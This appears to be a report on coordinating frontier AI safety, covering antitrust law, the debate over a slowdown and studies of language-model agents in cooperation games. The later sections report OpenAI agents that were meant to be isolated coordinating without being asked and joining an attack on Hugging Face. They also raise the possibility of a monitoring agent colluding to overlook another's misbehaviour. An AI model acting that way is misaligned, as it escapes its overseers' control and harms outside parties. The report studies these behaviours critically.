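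Sharing safety information is legally safer than agreeing to slow down, because each company still decides for itself what to build and when to release it. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint promise to invest in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The distinction is less clear when companies share information about future products. If developers told one another their release dates, a court might suspect that they were coordinating a delay.

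A common safety standard is harder to judge legally. Suppose developers agree that any model able to break into well-defended computers must pass a month of tests before release. This would delay models that fail, even though the developers haven't agreed to slow down. Courts usually treat technical standards more leniently than agreements that only limit output, particularly if the standard is open to everyone and tied to a specific danger. Developers could probably achieve some restraint through such a standard, though the outcome of a lawsuit would depend on the details.

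Courts have shielded some securities industry rules from antitrust suits because a federal agency supervises them. FINRA's arrangement with the government therefore offers an antitrust defense that the new standards authority would not have. By going ahead without government oversight, the three AI companies also have no government agency to enforce their standards.

### Who would gain from an exemption

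The case for an exemption rests as much on companies' uncertainty about the law as on the law itself. Felstead argues that the chance of an investigation can deter cautious companies from cooperating in ways a court would have allowed. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, although their wish to keep unreleased models secret would explain it just as well.

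Under Felstead's proposal, Congress could permit restrictions on output if they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are subject to review. A quicker route is for companies to ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would reassure them that the department wouldn't challenge it, but customers or competitors could still sue. In his September essay, Amodei likewise asked for government mediation or waivers for some kinds of coordination.

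Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He and Amodei can both be right. A company can hire evaluators, improve its monitoring and publish its tests without an exemption, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for its own weak safeguards. But a binding limit on every developer's pace probably needs an exemption or a law.

Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write them. Gomez has interests too, since Cohere competes with those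 companies and its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues rated. Even so, antitrust law exists partly because competitors who meet for the public good may end up discussing prices.

Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders depends on its form. Requiring every developer to wait 90 days between models would keep the leader in front, selling the best product with less fear of being overtaken. A cap on capability would let the others catch up, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait there. A cap is therefore harder to exploit, though expensive tests could still keep smaller companies from competing at the top. Hassabis and Amodei both propose to exempt companies behind the frontier, but newcomers would lose that protection once they could compete with the leaders.

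Some critics want a slowdown but don't trust the industry to run it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down.

### The case against slowing down

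The most common objection is that China won't slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump rejecting the idea of slowing down with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei accepts part of the objection, writing that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He therefore wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would lengthen that lead and allow a longer slowdown.

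Those controls make his third step harder. China's state-run Global Times called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. If China's government shares that view, it has little reason to accept inspections. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks a slowdown is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" given the state of the world.

Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement to reach would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on tests before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the hardest would be a slowdown or pause of all frontier development. He compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because satellites could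 count missile silos, while a training run looks much like other work in a data centre.

Other opponents reject the premise that AI might destroy humanity. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that such predictions are "not grounded on science" and that it is irresponsible to alarm people with them. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, but he has a point about the evidence. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and estimates of the risk are mostly averages of expert opinion.

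A slowdown would also delay any good that more advanced AI would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A six-month delay would then mean 500,000 more deaths. To justify those deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of a disaster that killed 100 million people by at least half a percentage point. Whether to support it therefore depends on how much six more months of safety research would reduce that chance. The loss would be smaller if hospitals and laboratories could get most of the benefit from existing models.

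## Cooperation between AI systems

Companies would make these agreements, but AI systems increasingly act on their behalf. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, and one company's purchasing agent may negotiate with another's sales agent. Agents that work for different owners need norms for much the same reasons as their owners do. To find out whether agents can settle on norms and keep them, researchers have mostly had language models, the text-producing systems behind most agents, play games designed for people.

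### The development race with AI players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the AI race that Domingos and Han ran with human players. In both versions, a safe choice moves a company forward 1 step, an unsafe one moves it 1.5 steps and earns 1.4 points more, and the race lasts at least five rounds. The winner's risk of losing everything also rises with its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Copies of the same model played both companies.

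The table gives the share of unsafe choices at each maximum risk for five of the seven models, with the human players for comparison.

| Maximum risk | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Human players | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3% | 57.7% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 15.1% | 49.6% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
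| 90% | 14.5% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, made unsafe choices 22% and 33% of the time over the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people. Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is close to the best strategy for a matched pair, because the payoff when both are unsafe is slightly higher than when both are safe at 10% risk, and much lower at 90%.

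People also varied much more than any one model did. A clustering program sorted the opening rounds into eleven patterns of play, and the human players used all eleven. Every Opus 5 record fell into two of them, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. So a model that matches the human average may still represent a group of people poorly.

If restraint depends on what rivals do, a player's choice should correlate with its opponent's last move. That move was the best predictor of people's next choice, with 48% of the weight in a statistical model. The figure was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices correlated more with its position in the race. These are correlations, and they are hard to interpret for models that almost always choose the same action.

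Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Racing theories predict more risk-taking as the number of competitors rises, but neither OpenAI model's unsafe rate rose steadily. The test is weak because the payoffs also changed with the size of the group. By the game's formula, a round in which everyone was safe earned each company a third of a point in a group of three but lost each company 0.2 points in a group of five.

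Instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt described a company's executive as highly risk-tolerant rather than highly risk-averse, the rate of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own willingness to take risks had not predicted how they raced.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but was right only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. When the researchers retold the same game as eight different stories, Qwen's share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. Opus 5's response to risk suggests that larger models follow the game better, but the researchers didn't run the same check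 on them.

### Paying into a common pot

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested individual incentives more directly. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. With all seven in one group, each contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the player who gave it.

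Before contributing, each player chose between two groups. In one, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The players couldn't talk. The table shows the results for most of the models and for people in an earlier experiment with a similar design.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
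|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| People | 18.3 | close to 0% by the end |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last four models reason at length before they answer, and three of them often contributed little or nothing. In one round, o1-mini explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is Olson's argument. The exception was o3-mini at medium reasoning, which never contributed so little. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from only one run each.

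People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Copies of Llama contributed almost everything with hardly any punishment. They already cooperated by default, so there was no dilemma to solve, which makes them more like Hetcher's encyclopaedia editors than like herders who cooperate only under threat.

The contrast between Llama and o1-mini persisted through several changes to the game. When the researchers described the game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free riding fell from 69% to 46%, while Llama's stayed at zero. When they raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, o1-mini contributed even less, although each token it contributed now returned more to it. An individualist account wouldn't predict that drop, but the result comes from a single run.

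These models date from early 2025 or before, so the difference between reasoning models and others may not have lasted. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in four games. When the games were played once with no additional rules, every model consistently chose the selfish action, whether or not it reasoned first. The researchers then matched the models against one another in every combination, which resembles agents serving different parties more closely than matches between copies do. They added one of four mechanisms at a time: repeated play with the same partner, a visible reputation, a mediator or a contract.

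Contracts and mediators worked best. In the prisoner's dilemma tested, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If the players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator achieves a similar result without payments. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both let it decide, and defect for a player that delegates alone, so a player can delegate without risk of exploitation.

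Cooperation through repeated play fell sharply when partners changed, which matters for agents on open networks because they may meet a new partner each time. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so the results support the individualist account. Models that would exploit one another in a single game cooperate once the rules reward cooperation.

### Talking, voting and making laws

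*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced a simulation in which AI agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the agents privately choose how much to take from a pool of up to 100 units, and whatever remains then doubles, to a maximum of 100. If five agents take 10 units each from a full pool, it recovers completely, but if they take 20 each, nothing is left. The game lasts at most 12 rounds, and the agents can talk between rounds.

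The best model in 2024 sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and communication was a key part of its success. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. This differs from free riding, because an agent can try to preserve the resource and still misjudge how fast it is being depleted.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) compares groups of five AI agents that could only talk during a fishing game with groups that could also make laws. The agents wrote these laws as short computer programs and passed them by majority vote. A law might cap catches, share out savings or remove a member. Each agent needed 7 fish a round, or 35 for all five. Rehm ran the game 40 times per condition across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and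 counted the runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| What the lake could supply each round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fish | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped when food was plentiful, though the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They did almost nothing under scarcity. A lake that supplies 28 fish can feed exactly four agents, so one solution was to remove a member early. Agents often proposed this, but a law passed only 1.6% of the time when its preview named the member it would remove.

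Two changes raised success in the harshest case from 2.5% to 27.5%: letting the models reason for longer and giving them a starting reserve of 100 units. Longer reasoning led them to propose and pass more removals, and they mostly used the reserve to keep everyone alive. More reasoning therefore helped the group here, whereas in the public goods game it was often associated with free riding.

Ostrom found that lasting groups tend to let members shape their own rules. The agents in this simulation had that power, and small changes in presentation affected how they used it. In a controlled test, the same removal law won 8% of votes when the preview named an immediate victim and 55% when the removal would come later. A gap remained when voters were shown the complete program, although most of them described the removal in their own words. In another test, one sentence of framing raised agents'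 approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

### Conventions and the few who can change them

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how conventions form using a game that, unlike those above, is purely about coordination. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random, and both agents in each pair picked a letter from the same list of ten. Agents gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each remembered only its last five meetings, and the prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

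Agents using three of the four models settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, while those using Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had failed, so a letter with a slight lead could spread to the whole group.

The groups developed preferences that their members had not started with and that tests of a single agent would have missed. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked each about half the time when they had no memory, but by their third meeting they chose M 56% of the time.

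Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. In the 2% case, one committed agent was enough to overturn the convention in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. These results support critical mass theory's claim that a few members can move a group, but they don't establish a general threshold.

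Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing accounts of this well-known game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that memorization would not explain why each model develops its own collective bias. This is a good answer about the bias, but it is less convincing about the agreement itself, because any model that had memorized the game could produce agreement.

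Agreeing on a letter is also much easier than keeping a safety norm, because no agent gains by choosing a different letter from the others. The experiment suggests that agents could agree on a common format for incident reports, for example, but it doesn't show that they would keep a precaution that slowed them down.

### When agents should not cooperate

The race game shows that cooperation does not always lead to safety. At 10% risk, a pair that cooperated perfectly to earn the most points would choose to be unsafe. Outside the laboratory, two shops' pricing agents might cooperate to keep prices high, or an agent monitoring another might agree to overlook its bad behaviour.

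METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files that July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Nobody had asked them to work together, and the company did not want the result. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, the sort of contribution that groups struggle to get, according to Olson's theory.

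The agents all worked for one company on similar tasks, so the incident is weak evidence of how agents with rival owners would behave. It does show that more cooperation isn't always a good goal. People need agents that keep useful agreements and refuse harmful ones, and a cooperation score from a game can't separate the two kinds of agreement.

### How AI systems differ from firms

Individualist accounts assume that the parties choose separately, but copies of one model with the same prompt will often choose alike. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, two players that always match can get only 3 each or 1 each, because neither can exploit the other. A copy's choice is evidence of what the other will do but doesn't cause it, so philosophers disagree about whether matching gives a copy a reason to be careful. In practice, matching doesn't guarantee care. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite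 raced against its own copies in 70% of choices even at the highest risk.

An AI agent doesn't bear its owner's losses. If one sentence in a prompt can make a cautious agent reckless, the incentives of whoever writes the prompt matter most. Two competing companies could run copies of the same cautious model and still tell them to race.

Structural theories of collective action rely on the number of members in a group, but anyone with enough computing power can add AI agents. An owner can therefore buy a critical mass, and a vote among agents favours whoever runs the most copies. Reputation also matters less if an agent caught cheating can return under a new name. Applying Ostrom's principle that a group must define its membership would therefore probably require a register that links each agent to a responsible owner.

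Companies could trust each other's promises much more easily if they could read the code that carries them out. Suppose two companies each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. One possible program is "be careful if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise go fast". If both companies submit it, both are careful and each gets 3. A company that submitted anything else would face a fast rival and get at most 1. Neither company needs a future round or a regulator to enforce the agreement.

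Reading an agent's code to predict what it will do works for short programs, and the mediator in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments is similar because its whole plan is public. It doesn't work for a language model, because someone can have all the model's weights and still be unable to predict its behavior. Even when the laws were readable, Rehm's agents voted differently on the same removal depending on when it would take effect.

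**Shared practice.** Researchers learn standards from colleagues and may defend them after changing jobs. A model acquires most of its habits in training, before it meets any other agent, so a developer can give every copy the same standard at once and remove it from all of them in the next version. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 reacted very differently to the same pair of letters, so a convention that is stable among agents today may not survive an update. Agents in the convention game adjusted to one another, much like the riders in Barnes's cavalry, but with a memory of only five meetings they could not build up the experience that members of a profession use to judge new cases.

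### From games to deployed agents

The points in these games are worth nothing to the models, and in most of the games, copies of the same model played each other. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* notes that the original shared-resource simulation gave every agent the same role and rights, unlike companies, whose roles and rights always differ. None of the experiments used the models that led the rankings at the end of 2026.

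Deployed agents also have options that a game leaves out. They can search for information, work for days and find ways to communicate that nobody planned for, as OpenAI's agents did. But their owners can watch them, shut them down and limit their access. So if a model rarely makes unsafe choices in a race between imaginary companies, that is weak evidence that it would be careful with real software.

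The experiments are more useful as warnings. If a change of wording reverses a model's behaviour under the same rules, developers shouldn't rely on that behaviour in settings they haven't tested. A more realistic test would have agents built on rival companies' models negotiate real purchases under private instructions from different owners. Researchers could then change one owner's instructions, or replace that owner's model with a newer version, and see whether the other agents still followed the norm.
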